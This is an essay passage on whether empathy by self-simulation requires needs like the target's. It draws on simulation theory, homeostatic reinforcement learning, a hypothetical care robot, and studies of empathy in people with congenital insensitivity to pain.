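# Whether empathy by self-simulation requires needs like the target's

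## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In empathy by self-simulation, an observer uses their own mind and body as a model to understand or share the state of another, the target. For example, a man who hears a manager shout at a colleague imagines being in the colleague's place, notices that he feels humiliated, and concludes that the colleague does too. According to simulation theory, people understand other minds mainly in this way. The method relies on some likeness between observer and target. It is hardest to say how much likeness is required, and of what kind, when the observer lacks the need behind the target's state.

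Suppose a care robot in a hospital waiting room monitors its battery charge, its processor load and the damage sensors in its arms. Near it sit a woman who has not eaten since yesterday, a man whose wife died that morning and a boy with a broken wrist. What could the robot learn about them from its own states? Its battery also runs down and needs recharging, which gives it a starting point for understanding the woman's hunger. Its damage sensors locate harm on its body, much as the boy's pain does. It has no such obvious starting point for the widower's grief. The robot could still know a good deal about all three from what people have said and written about hunger, fractures and grief. Such knowledge, built from observation, testimony or text rather than from having the same states, is a learned model. Would a robot with only a learned model be missing anything, and would the people in the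 waiting room be worse off for it?

Researchers around the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio have made this a practical question. In 2019, Damasio and Kingson Man proposed giving machines internal variables that stand for their own "integrity" or "health", as Crable recounts in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) later called for artificially vulnerable AI as a protection against sociopathic robots. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that machines that can break down permanently would share a predicament with living things, and that this could help the two understand and perhaps trust each other.

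### The parts of empathy

"Empathy" is a loose word, and an answer that holds for one of the things it covers may fail for another.

Affective sharing is coming to feel something like what the target feels because the target feels it. A mother watches her daughter forget her lines on stage, and her own stomach tightens. She knows that the fright is her daughter's. This knowledge distinguishes affective sharing from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* lists as emotional contagion, where someone in a panicking crowd starts to panic and takes the feeling for their own. Writers disagree about how close the match has to be. *Imaging empathy and prosocial emotions* (Lamm, Rütgen and Wagner, 2019) uses a definition on which the observer's feeling has the same form as the target's. The psychologist Martin Hoffman requires only that the feeling suit the target's situation better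 than the observer's own. His definition therefore includes the sadness of an adult watching a child who plays happily, unaware of her own grave diagnosis. This is not affective sharing, because the child feels no sadness. Affective sharing requires at least a rough match, which an observer without the target's needs may be unable to achieve.

Perspective-taking is working out what the target thinks, wants or feels by considering the situation from the target's side. For example, a host sees a non-drinking guest holding a full glass of wine and guesses that he is looking for somewhere to put it down without a fuss. She can do this without feeling awkward herself. She might ask how she would feel in his place, or she might ask how he feels, and the choice can affect her own feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues found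 that people told to imagine themselves in a sufferer's situation became more upset on their own account as well as more sympathetic. Self-simulation relies on asking "how would I feel?", at least as a starting point.

An observer can also reach the right conclusion without taking anyone's perspective. Someone who knows what depression is and hears that an acquaintance has been diagnosed with it can infer that she is sad. Some psychologists count this as cognitive empathy. That label blurs the difference between inference and perspective-taking, which matters here because the inference relies entirely on a learned model, and an observer who had never been sad could make it just as well.

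Empathic concern is a feeling for the target that aims at the target's welfare, whether or not it matches what the target feels. For example, a father sitting up with a feverish child does not feel ill, but he feels tenderness and worry, and he wants the fever to break. Other writers call this sympathy or compassion. Lamm and colleagues describe it as "feeling for" someone, in contrast to affective sharing, which is "feeling as" they do. A shared feeling can lead to concern, but concern may not require one, since a fairly detached recognition that somebody is in need could be enough.

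Personal distress is an observer's own upset at another's suffering, and it motivates the observer to seek relief for himself. For example, a hospital visitor might feel so faint at the sight of a friend's wound that he makes an excuse and leaves. Leaving relieves his distress but doesn't help the friend, so a theory of helping must distinguish distress from concern, even though the wound causes both.

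These reactions tend to occur together. In the encyclopedia's example, a mourner at the funeral of a friend's child may become sad because others there are sad, imagine what the parents are going through, feel sorry for them, and slightly resent having had to come on a busy day. To find out which of these reactions leads people to help, researchers have to distinguish them, which many early studies did not do.

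### Needs, set points and drives

A need is a condition that an agent must keep within bounds to go on functioning, such as blood sugar, body temperature or, for a robot, battery charge. Each is a regulated variable, which is a quantity that changes by itself or under outside influence and that the agent acts to bring back towards a preferred value, called its set point.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this old idea from physiology into a rule for learning. Write h for the present value of the variable and h* for its set point. The drive D measures how far the need is from being met. In its simplest useful form it is the squared distance,

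D = (h* − h)²,

which is zero when the need is met and grows faster and faster as the variable strays. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that the action brings about, D before minus D after. Food has no fixed worth on this account. It is worth whatever it does for the body that eats it.

A simulation by Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, supplies convenient numbers. Their artificial agents have an energy level with a set point of 0, and each piece of food adds 0.1. An agent at −0.3 has a drive of 0.09. It eats one piece, rises to −0.2, and its drive falls to 0.04, so the reward is 0.05. An agent at −0.1 that eats the same piece reaches the set point exactly, and its drive falls from 0.01 to 0, a reward of 0.01. The hungrier agent gets five times as much out of the same food. An agent already at 0 that eats anyway ends up at 0.1 with a drive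 of 0.01, and its reward is negative. (The calculation leaves out the small amount of energy that the agents burn at every step, and the constant by which Yoshida and Man multiply all rewards.)

An animal stays alive by keeping its drive low, and Keramati and Gutkin show that rewarding falls in drive serves this goal if the agent discounts, which means that it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The course of action that collects the most discounted reward is then also the one that keeps the discounted sum of drives lowest, so the agent does best by meeting its needs soon. If the agent instead simply adds up its rewards over a week, every rise in drive cancels against a later fall, and the total depends only on its drive at the start and end. An agent that starved for six days and ate on the seventh would score as well as one that ate every day.

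For an agent with several needs, drive is the sum of the squared distances. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula is more flexible, and they choose its exponents so that a strong unrelated need, such as thirst, makes food less rewarding. In the plain sum of squares, thirst doesn't affect how rewarding food is. Both formulas give a single number, which measures how badly off an agent is but not what it lacks. A robot with a nearly flat battery and a robot with an overheating processor can have exactly the same drive. An observer who knew a target's exact drive would therefore still not know whether it needed food or warmth.

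Behaviour also doesn't always reveal the present state of a need. Animals eat and drink before any deficit is measurable. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared because the animals learned to counter it in advance. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They were responding to a drop they expected, so an observer who inferred from the response that they were cold would have been wrong.

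The hungry person in the waiting room fits the definition well. The person in pain fits it less directly, because pain signals a threat to intact tissue, which the body must preserve. The widower's grief fits least clearly. One can say that he has lost company, security or help with the rent, all of which people try to maintain, but it is hard to name a variable with a set point that his wife's death has pushed out of bounds, and harder still to say what would bring it back.

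### What "needs like the target's" can mean

Two needs can be alike in their object, the thing that satisfies them. Two hungry people both need food. The robot needs a charging cable and the woman in the waiting room needs food, so their needs have completely different objects.

Two agents' needs can be alike in functional role, meaning what the need does for the agent and what happens when it goes unmet. Stored energy in a body and charge in a battery are both stores that activity draws down and that must not run out. Likeness in role is a matter of degree. The weakest form requires only a variable and a set point, which a thermostat also has. A closer likeness would include what Yoshida and Man call vulnerability, where the state of the need affects the agent's ability to meet it. A starving animal, for example, grows too weak to search for food. A robot that performs identically at 80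 per cent charge and at 8 per cent, and then stops, lacks this vulnerability.

Two needs can also be alike in felt quality, that is, in what it is like to have them. The robot may have no feeling to compare with the target's. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes Man and Damasio's own 2019 statement that "Today's robots lack feelings." Building a variable with a set point into a machine gives it a need in the functional sense, but the drive equation does not establish whether that would also give it a feeling.

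Two people can also share a need in one sense but not another. Many old people feel little thirst when their bodies are short of water. A dehydrated man of eighty-five and a dehydrated man of twenty-five have a need with the same object and the same role, but perhaps only the younger man feels parched. So the claim that empathy requires shared needs could mean that the needs must have the same object, play the same role or feel the same. A battery can give a machine a need that plays the same role as a person's, but this doesn't support an argument that depends on the needs feeling alike.

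### What the likeness might be for

The word "requires" is also ambiguous. Needs like the target's might be required to identify the target's state, to grasp what the state is like, or to care about it.

Identifying a state means judging correctly what it is and, in the useful cases, what caused it and what would change it. This is fairly easy to check, because the target can usually say whether the observer is right, and a correct identification helps predict what the target will do or accept.

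Grasping what a state is like is harder to check and harder to describe. Philosophers usually explain it through examples of its absence. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, the neuroscientist Mary has grown up in a black-and-white room and, despite her scientific knowledge, does not know what it feels like to see red. Thomas Nagel argued that humans cannot imagine what it is like to be a bat, since they lack the physical machinery for a bat's experiences. A person who has never gone hungry is like Mary, who has the eyes and brain needed to see red and only has to leave the room. A robot with no metabolism seems closer to Nagel's human trying to imagine being a bat. Many philosophers who write on empathy are less pessimistic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, they hold that such understanding comes in degrees, and that an observer can get closer through testimony and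 by skilfully recombining their own experiences.

Caring about a state means that the observer wants it to change for the target's sake. This is empathic concern again, and it shows in what the observer does when helping is burdensome and leaving is easy.

The answer can be yes for one of these and no for another. For example, a nurse who has never smoked may treat a smoker who is four hours into a hospital stay, pacing and snapping at people. His body has come to keep nicotine near a set level, and the nurse has no such need in any of the senses above. She identifies the craving at once from the hours since he was admitted and the stain on his fingers. She also cares about it, and fetches a patch before he asks. But she may not grasp what the craving is like. She can think of being hungry or lying awake, and wonder how close that comes. Another smoker in the next bed has the same need and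 knows precisely how it feels, but keeps his last cigarette to himself. Sharing the need gave him the grasp that the nurse may lack, but it did not make him kinder.

Clinical evidence also suggests that identifying what someone feels and caring about it can occur separately. Zaki and Ochsner (2016), in *Empathy*, report that people with psychopathy often understand what others feel but callously disregard their welfare. People with autism often have difficulty working out what others think, yet commonly show typical levels of distress and concern when somebody suffers. Both groups need food, warmth and an intact body as other people do, so differences in those needs cannot explain the differences in caring. Researchers disagree about which process is impaired in psychopathy. Zaki and Ochsner think it is affective sharing, so that people with psychopathy understand another person's state but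 do not come to feel it themselves. Lamm and colleagues think the problem may come later, in a lack of compassion and possibly in the step that turns a shared feeling into compassion. If they are right, an observer could have needs like the target's, identify the target's state correctly, even feel some of it, and still not be moved to help.

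## How self-simulation works, and where it assumes that minds are alike

Simulation theory began as an account of how people identify one another's mental states. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed a version in 1986, and Alvin Goldman later worked out a detailed one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), which Gordon co-wrote, sets out their disagreements, including some that bear on how alike two minds have to be.

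### Goldman's procedure

Suppose Ana wants to know what her friend Tom will do. He has missed the last bus, it is raining, and he lives an hour's walk away. She first takes in his situation, including the rain, the distance and the money he has on him. She then creates pretend inputs by imagining wanting to get to his home and believing that the last bus has gone. She feeds these into the process she uses for her own decisions and runs it "off-line", so it produces a decision to call a taxi but she doesn't call one.

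While the decision process runs, she has to keep out any beliefs and wishes of her own that Tom doesn't share, which Goldman calls quarantining. For example, she may know that a friend is about to drive past the bus stop, or she may enjoy walking in the rain. Finally, she recognizes the output as a decision to call a taxi and attributes it to Tom. The procedure also works for feelings if the observer runs an emotion process instead. When the man imagined a manager shouting at him, the pretend situation was the input and humiliation was the output.

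Pretence and quarantine both affect what goes into the process. Ana can pretend to believe what Tom believes and to want what he wants, but she uses her own process to turn these into a decision. Goldman's procedure therefore assumes that her mind turns beliefs and wishes into decisions in the same way as his. If being stranded in the dark makes Tom panic but would not make Ana panic, she can get all his beliefs and wishes right and still predict the wrong decision.

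Quarantine, or holding back one's own states, takes effort and often fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulation theorists think that people start by attributing their own current states to others and adjust only when they notice a relevant difference. People tend to assume, for example, that others know what they themselves know. Goldman (2008), in *Mirroring, Mindreading, and Simulation*, discusses a bodily case that the philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont put to him. An observer with terrible back pain watches someone carry a heavy box, feels pain, and concludes that the carrier is in pain too, when the carrier is comfortable. This error, called egocentric projection, comes from the condition of the observer's back that day, and it can occur even if the two people have backs of exactly the same kind. Simulation theorists count such errors as evidence for their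 view, since people would be likely to make them if they used their own minds as the model.

### The automatic route

Ana used her imagination deliberately. Goldman also describes an automatic route, mirroring, in which seeing someone's expression or behaviour triggers the same kind of state in the observer. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, Wicker and colleagues showed people videos of disgusted faces and later had them inhale foul smells. The left anterior insula responded preferentially to both. Goldman does not regard the mirrored disgust as an attribution, because the observer still has to classify it as disgust and judge that the other person feels it.

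An overlap in brain activity doesn't show that feeling disgust helps anyone recognize it. Huntington's disease provides better evidence because it damages the disgust mechanism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, people with the disease have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognizing it in faces, although their perception and their knowledge of what disgust is remain intact. Yet they recognize disgust normally from other visual cues. The philosopher Luca Barlassina concluded from this that simulation explains only part of how people recognize disgust. An observer who loses the capacity for a state seems to lose one way of identifying it in others but keep another.

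Goldman argues that mirroring is less prone to error than imagination but covers a narrower range of states. A face can show disgust or pain, for example, but not a belief that the last bus has gone.

### The perception-action model

Preston and de Waal, in *Ultimate and proximate bases of empathy*, argue that empathy in general is based on an automatic process of this kind. In their perception-action model, perceiving another's state activates the observer's own representations of the state, the situation, the person and the expression. Suppose a woman sees her brother burn his hand on a pan. His cry activates her representation of pain, the pan activates what she has learned about burns, and seeing him activates what she knows of him from years of experience. The activation spreads to brain areas that prepare responses, unless something inhibits it, so she may wince and pull back her own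 hand. Newborn babies, who inhibit very little, cry when they hear other babies cry. An adult's response need not match the target's. Someone who watches another person drown may become afraid too, but may also feel an urge to jump in, which Preston and de Waal think people have to learn.

Experience builds up these representations, so Preston and de Waal predict that people will empathize more with those they know, those who resemble them and those in situations they have been in. A sister knows how her brother usually reacts to pain and what an injured hand will mean for his work, and she can read his distress from slighter signs than a stranger could. Preston and de Waal explain the effect of resemblance by analogy with how people recognize categories. A robin activates the representation of a bird more strongly than a penguin does, because it has more in common with a typical bird. Similarly,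 a monkey moving its arm should activate a person's representation of that movement more strongly than a rat would, and a rat more strongly than a reptile.

Some evidence comes from monkeys that had learned to press a bar to spare another monkey a shock. After this response had died out, pictures of monkeys could bring it back, and pictures of familiar monkeys worked better than pictures of strangers. The sight of a live rat receiving shocks did not bring it back. The rat had a body to protect, as monkeys do, and was actually being hurt, whereas the pictures only looked like monkeys. The response depended on the target's likeness to a monkey in appearance and behavior, rather than in needs.

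As evidence that past experience matters, Preston and de Waal cite rats that watched another rat receive shocks. The observers showed fear by pressing a food bar less often, but they soon got used to the sight. Rats that had received shocks themselves went on pressing less for at least ten days. Preston and de Waal infer that these rats had a richer representation of the other's state. For cases in which the other rat's shock had reliably come before the observer's own, they also accept the simpler explanation that the observer was afraid for itself. On either explanation, experience increased the rats' distress but did not make them more helpful.

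The human evidence on similarity is limited in a different way, because it concerns perceived similarity. In a 1975 experiment by Dennis Krebs, men watched another man receive shocks or win money. Those whom Krebs had led to feel similar to him had stronger physical reactions, reported more distress at the shocks and helped more. But the observers' bodies and needs were much like the other man's whether or not they felt similar to him. So perceived similarity might still increase empathy in an observer whose needs differ from the target's.

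At the most basic level, the model requires the observer to be familiar enough with the target, or similar enough to it, to perceive its state directly. Experience with a target can therefore partly make up for differences between the two. Preston and de Waal's example is Lucy, a chimpanzee who grew up in a human family and, by the family's account, brought the wife food and tried to comfort her when she was ill. This is an anecdote, and because chimpanzees share most human bodily needs, it supports the claim only for modest differences.

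Preston and de Waal at first said that, judged by its outcome, empathy occurs when a person's actions aim to relieve the target's distress. By 2017 they held that empathy doesn't always lead to helping and that people can help without sharing a feeling. They also held that accuracy varies with the observer's attention, motivation and relevant past experience. They still thought that deliberate perspective-taking uses the observer's own representations.

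### Hume on resemblance and Smith on childbirth

The view that likeness helps people share feelings is much older than these theories. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (published from 1739), David Hume described how one person's grief becomes another's. The observer first infers the grief from outward signs, such as tears, and so has only an idea of it, which then grows so vivid that it becomes actual grief. Hume thought human beings are so alike that everyone can find in themselves some parallel to any passion they notice in others. He thought this resemblance makes it easier for the idea to become a feeling, a step that comes after the observer has identified the passion.

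In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith began with a procedure closer to Ana's. He argued that because we can't feel what others feel, we form an idea of it by considering what we would feel in their situation. An example near the end of the book, of a man sympathizing with a woman in childbirth, doesn't fit this account, because he cannot imagine himself, in his own person and character, suffering her pains.

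Smith was replying to philosophers who thought sympathy was a form of self-love. They could say that if I pity you by picturing your misfortune happening to me, I am really pitying myself. Smith answered that when he consoles a father who has lost his only son, he asks what he would suffer if he were that father, not what he himself would suffer if he had a son who died. In his imagination he changes his person and character as well as his circumstances.

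The childbirth case is a problem for what *Two Mechanisms for Simulating Other Minds* calls self-projection, in which the observer stays as he is and imagines only his situation changing. The man can't do this for labour, because a body like his cannot be in labour. He has to imagine being the woman, and for that he needs a substitute state, such as the worst cramp he has ever had. But he can't learn from the cramp that labour pains come in waves, or that they may go on for a day. He has to learn that from her, from a midwife or from a book.

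Smith assumed that the man sympathizes, and most people who have waited outside a delivery room would agree. The example is good evidence that someone can care about a pain his own body could never produce, but much weaker evidence that he grasps what the pain is like. Smith's argument did not depend on the man grasping this.

### Gordon's and Heal's versions

Gordon's version is close to Smith's. To understand someone, say Mr Tees, the observer imagines being Mr Tees in his situation, much as an actor becomes a character, so that "I" refers to Mr Tees. Goldman's observer has to recognize a state of her own and then attribute it to someone else. Gordon thinks neither step is necessary, because an observer who imagines being Mr Tees in this way is already representing his state.

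Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, suggests that the likeness arises because the brain uses the same inputs to plan one's own actions and to interpret other people's, and changes them only when a prediction fails. He compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last and records only the differences. If a woman steps to one side, the observer explains this by the puddle in her path. If a man looking at his phone walks straight into the puddle, the observer removes it from the inputs for him, and so treats him as not knowing about it. The observer can adjust for differences in position in the same way. A bear approaching someone else doesn't threaten a distant onlooker, but the onlooker can mentally move to where the bear is heading and find it threatening from there.

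Gordon's observer therefore doesn't have to believe that the target is like her. If she doesn't adjust the inputs, she will be right wherever the two of them respond alike. Gordon accepts that the method would need extensive correction between very different cultures, and the same should be true between very different bodies. Most people find a sandwich inviting when they are hungry, which is enough to explain why the hungry woman in the waiting room keeps looking at one. The care robot doesn't find sandwiches inviting, wherever it is in the room. It would also have to notice that it was getting her wrong before it could correct for this, and someone who goes hungry quietly may do nothing that it failed to predict.

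Heal limits simulation to reasoning. Suppose you want sushi and believe you can order it from a particular restaurant. If I know this, I can work out that you will call the restaurant, because I would draw the same conclusion from the same wish and belief. But if I know only that you have taken a certain drug, I can't work out its effects on your mood by reasoning, and Heal thinks I need information about the drug. The robot could work out by simulation that a woman who wants to eat, and believes the canteen shuts at six, will ask how long the queue is. But a day without food may also make her irritable. She doesn't become irritable by reasoning, so on Heal's view the robot would have to know that hunger can affect people this way. Heal's limit lets observers simulate people whose needs are very different from their own, but much of what those needs do to people falls outside simulation.

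Heal also disagrees with definitions that tie simulation to shared machinery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts a definition on which one state simulates another only if it resembles it and comes from reusing the same type of mechanism. This excludes an imaginary super-reasoner called Rosanna, who produces a perfect visual image of a banana by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of vision. It would also exclude a robot that used medical textbooks to construct a state resembling hunger, for the same reason. Heal imagines a person who has one mechanism for real decisions and another for imagined ones, both following the same principles. If the imagined decisions count as simulations of the real ones, simulation requires common principles but not common machinery. A robot built differently from humans could then simulate their decisions if it used the same principles.

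### How unlikeness produces error

The assumption of likeness can be stated exactly. Let x be a situation, f(x) the observer's response to it and g(x) the target's. An observer who simulates without correcting attributes f(x) to the target, so her error is

e(x) = f(x) − g(x).

Suppose an observer estimates how much pain a man feels from eating a chilli pepper by imagining eating it herself. She would rate the pain at 7 out of 10, but he grew up eating chillies and would rate it at 2. If she doesn't correct for this difference, she overestimates his pain by 5 points and may take away food he is enjoying.

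To get the rating right without correction, she needs f(x) = g(x) only for this pepper, and the two of them could differ about everything else. Some purposes require even less similarity. For example, if both people's ratings rise with the heat of the pepper, she can tell which of two peppers will hurt him more, even though both her ratings are too high.

She has to subtract e(x) to correct her estimate, but she can't calculate e(x) without knowing g(x). She will learn more about f by tasting more peppers, but nothing about g. Her own experience of tasting peppers is compatible with his rating this one 2, 7 or 10.

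It helps if he tells her that his rating is 2, but she still needs a rule for other peppers. She might suppose that he always feels 5 points less pain than she does, or that he always feels two-sevenths as much. For a hotter pepper that she would rate at 9, the first rule gives 4 and the second about 2.6. For a mild one that she would rate at 3, the first rule gives −2, which is not a possible rating, and the second gives about 0.9. A fixed difference therefore can't be right for every pepper. To find a rule that works for all of them, she needs more reports from him or some knowledge of how people get used to chillies, and with either she would be starting to build a learned model.

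She may also be wrong about the situation. If she mistakes the pepper for a milder one, x′, she attributes f(x′), and her total error is

f(x′) − g(x) = [f(x′) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)].

The first bracket is her mistake about the pepper, and the second is the difference between her and the target. If she would rate the milder pepper at 2, the first bracket is −5 and the second is 5, so they cancel and she attributes exactly the right amount of pain. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that an observer resembles the target.

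Someone who cannot feel pain would rate every pepper at 0. Any fraction of 0 is still 0, so the correct answer would have to come entirely from information about other people. A robot with no mouth has no response of its own to correct. The equation measures only errors in identifying a state, not errors in understanding what it is like.

### Theory, simulation and mixtures of the two

The main rival to simulation theory is the theory-theory, the view that people understand others by applying a theory of how minds work. One principle of such a theory might be that people who want something, and believe an action will get it for them, will usually decide to do it. Most people could not state the principles they use. Some theory-theorists think children construct these principles from evidence, much as scientists do, and others think the core of the theory is innate. In a passage quoted in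 *Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Heal allows that the theory might be only a "melange of low level rules of thumb".

An observer using a theory could predict the target's response to the chilli from the rule that people who grow up eating chillies mind them less. She would not use her own rating of 7, but she would need to know a lot about minds. According to the encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory*, simulation theorists doubt that ordinary adults and children know that much, even unconsciously. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare using a theory to predicting an aeroplane's flight from aerodynamics, and simulation to building and testing a model of the aeroplane. In self-simulation, the observer uses her own mind as the model, so she does not have to build one.

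It is often hard to tell from people's judgements which method they are using. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people infer someone's goal by working backwards from the person's actions, using a theory of how people plan. Gordon points out that they acknowledged their data would fit equally well if observers were instead running their own planning process backwards.

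Many researchers now accept some mixture of theory and simulation. An observer can often rely on a rule, such as that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar. But the rule may fail if he finds the dollar while searching for a lost hundred-dollar bill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people notice such exceptions by putting themselves in the other's place. Some hybrid accounts make theory central and add simulation where it helps, while Goldman's and Heal's make simulation central and add theory.

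Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation is really theorizing. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on what I know about bridges. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman conceded that a theory has to guide the simulation when two systems differ radically, but said that when they are relevantly alike, the observer can run her own process and see what it produces. Frank Jackson replied that she would still be assuming that people are alike, which is itself a piece of theory. Simulationists answer that a process can depend on a fact without anyone knowing it, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure whether or not anyone knows chemistry.

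This answer is convincing for simulation without correction. It doesn't cover the observer who turns a 7 into a 2, because she is now relying on information about the target instead of likeness. To that extent Dennett is right. Whether she is still simulating at all depends on how she uses the information. Suppose she multiplies her own rating by two-sevenths, and a heavy cold dulls her mouth so that she now rates the pepper at 3.5. Her estimate of his pain falls to 1, which is wrong but shows that her own response was contributing to the estimate. If she simply remembers that he said 2, her estimate will stay at 2 even if her mouth is numb, and she is using a learned model whether or not she winces.

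Simulation contributes more when the simulator uses information about the target at the start. Suppose a woman who likes dogs learns that a colleague is terrified of them. She is afraid of heights, and she uses that fear as a substitute for his. She can then predict that he will take the long way round to avoid a neighbour's garden, invent an excuse for turning down a dinner invitation and feel foolish about both, without needing a separate rule for each prediction. Dennett's objection fails here because the one fact she learned doesn't contain these predictions, which her own mind produced. They will be correct only to the extent that his fear of dogs works like her fear of heights, and she has to ask him or watch what he does to find out whether it does.

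## Empathizing with a pain one has never felt

A woman who is afraid of heights can use that fear to understand a colleague who is afraid of dogs. A person with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, has never felt pain from an injury and so has no experience that close to draw on when a friend breaks a wrist. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, cites a woman who often learned that she was burning herself only from the smell.

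People with congenital insensitivity to pain still need intact skin and bones, and they often come to serious harm because they feel no pain to warn them. They need the same thing as anyone else, and the need plays the same role in their lives. Only the feeling is missing. The care robot in the waiting room has sensors that warn it of damage, as these people do not, though it perhaps feels nothing. If empathy for the boy with the broken wrist depends on knowing how such an injury feels, people with congenital insensitivity should be bad at it.

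How well someone who has never felt pain can recognize it in others should depend on their method. If they imagine themselves in the other person's place without correcting for the difference between them, they would conclude that a broken wrist doesn't hurt. On Preston and de Waal's perception-action model, seeing someone in pain would activate only a limited representation of pain. If they use a learned model of other people's pain, they might do quite well, since people talk about pain a great deal.

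### Judging pain from words, faces and falls

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, gave people with the condition several kinds of evidence about other people's pain. Twelve patients took part, according to Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post that quotes from the paper. To check that the patients felt no pain, the researchers first pricked, pressed and pinched their limbs and faces, and applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. None grimaced, pulled away or showed discomfort.

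The patients and a large control group filled in a questionnaire about imaginary situations, such as getting a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They rated how much each would hurt on a scale from 1 to 10, once for themselves and once for other people. The patients' ratings for other people did not differ from the controls'. Both groups also judged pain from facial expressions, and their answers were very similar.

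The results differed for clips from a website of accident videos. In one, a skateboarder landed on his back, and in another, a woman fell forward on a treadmill. The clips included no pained faces or cries. The patients rated the pain lower than the controls did, disagreed more among themselves in their ratings, and had weaker unpleasant reactions to the clips.

The most likely explanation is that the questionnaire and the faces both carried information from people who feel pain. Anyone who reads about drilling a tooth "without a painkiller" can tell that dentists normally think one necessary, and a grimace is the sufferer's own reaction. A silent fall shows only how fast someone was moving and what they landed on, so the observer has to infer how much it hurt. Self-simulation would have to contribute most on this task, which is the one of the three where the patients' judgements differed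 from the controls'.

However, the patients rated some falls above the bottom of the scale and disagreed with one another. If they had simply been basing their ratings on their own response, they would all have given every fall the lowest rating. Their disagreement is not surprising, because each patient had to work out a measure from other people's reactions. The controls had all fallen over at some time, which gave them a roughly common measure.

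Everyone also filled in a questionnaire on emotional empathy, meaning how readily they felt what others felt. The two groups had similar scores. Patients with higher scores saw more pain in both the faces and the falls, but there was no such connection among the controls.

This result is unusual because people normally think an observer recognizes pain first and then cares about it. The patients' emotional involvement may have helped them recognize the pain. A man who has broken a bone can see that a fall was bad even if he doesn't much care about the person who fell. A patient has to make an effort to reach the same judgement, and one who feels more for other people may try harder. Patients who think of themselves as empathic might also give high ratings because they think an empathic person should. With only twelve patients, one or two unusual people could also strongly affect the correlation.

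Danziger, Prkachin and Willer concluded that people don't need a normal experience of pain to perceive or empathize with pain in others. They contrasted their patients with the hero of Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain*, who cannot feel pain and grows up to be a skilled but unfeeling surgeon. But they warned that an observer without this experience may greatly underestimate pain when emotional cues are missing, unless he is empathic enough to compensate. This would matter in an emergency department, where some patients are stoical and others are unconscious.

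### What the brain scans showed

Danziger then worked with Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron on a brain-imaging study, *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (2009). Jarrett reports in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain* (2009) that they scanned 13 patients and 13 controls. They used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, while the participants saw injuries, such as a finger caught in a pair of shears, and faces twisted in pain.

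The anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex usually become active both when people are in pain and when they see someone else in pain. The researchers expected less activity there in the patients, according to a passage quoted in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009). They expected the patients to rely more on regions along the midline of the brain, which people use to take another's emotional perspective.

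Both regions responded in the patients as well as in the controls. Danziger says in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine* that his team had expected a huge difference and "saw the contrary". In the controls, stronger activity in the insula and mid-cingulate accompanied stronger physical arousal, but Jarrett reports that this was not so in the patients. The controls' bodies seem to have been more involved in their reaction.

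The midline regions were also involved as expected, but only in that they were more active in patients with higher empathy scores. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in physicians, lists the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate among these regions, along with an area further back in the cingulate whose activity tracked the scores when patients looked at faces. The controls' scores had little relation to their midline activity. In both the 2006 and the 2009 study, then, empathy scores were related to responses to pain in the patients but not in the controls. The agreement is encouraging, although the condition is so rare that some patients may have taken part in both studies.

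According to Danziger, people who cannot feel physical pain have to rely on emotional brain regions, and their empathy is "far from automatic". He suggests that they may relate the physical pain they see to emotional pain they have felt. The insula and mid-cingulate also respond to grief and social exclusion, so activity there would be consistent with this. Emotional pain would then be their substitute state. A patient looking at the finger in the shears could recall the week after her father's death, when she felt terrible and could do nothing to stop it, and attribute a similar feeling to the finger's owner.

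This substitute could be a good one if the philosophers de Vignemont and Jacob are right in *What Is It like to Feel Another's Pain?* They divide pain into a sensorimotor part and an affective part. For the owner of the finger, the sensorimotor part would include the crushing sensation and its location, and the affective part would be how awful it is. On their view, an observer who empathizes with someone's pain imagines only the affective part. An observer who imagines the sensorimotor part has "contagious" pain, as when someone sees the shears close and feels a twinge in their own finger. If they are right, empathizing with pain does not involve the part that the patients are missing.

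As a substitute for pain, grief may help a patient understand that a fall was horrible for the gymnast, but she can't use it to judge whether the pain was a 4 or an 8, or whether it will be gone by the evening. This would explain why patients misjudged the silent falls but did well when they could see the intensity in a face.

The scans do not show directly that patients use emotional pain in this way. The evidence would be stronger if, for example, bereaved patients judged the pain of falls more accurately than other patients. The suggestion depends largely on how one interprets activity in the insula and mid-cingulate.

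### Why the same activity need not mean the same pain

Scientists often call the insula, the cingulate cortex and several other regions the "pain matrix" because they respond reliably when something hurts. Activity in these regions probably indicates something other than pain, because otherwise the 2009 results would imply that people who had never felt pain began to feel it when they saw a photograph.

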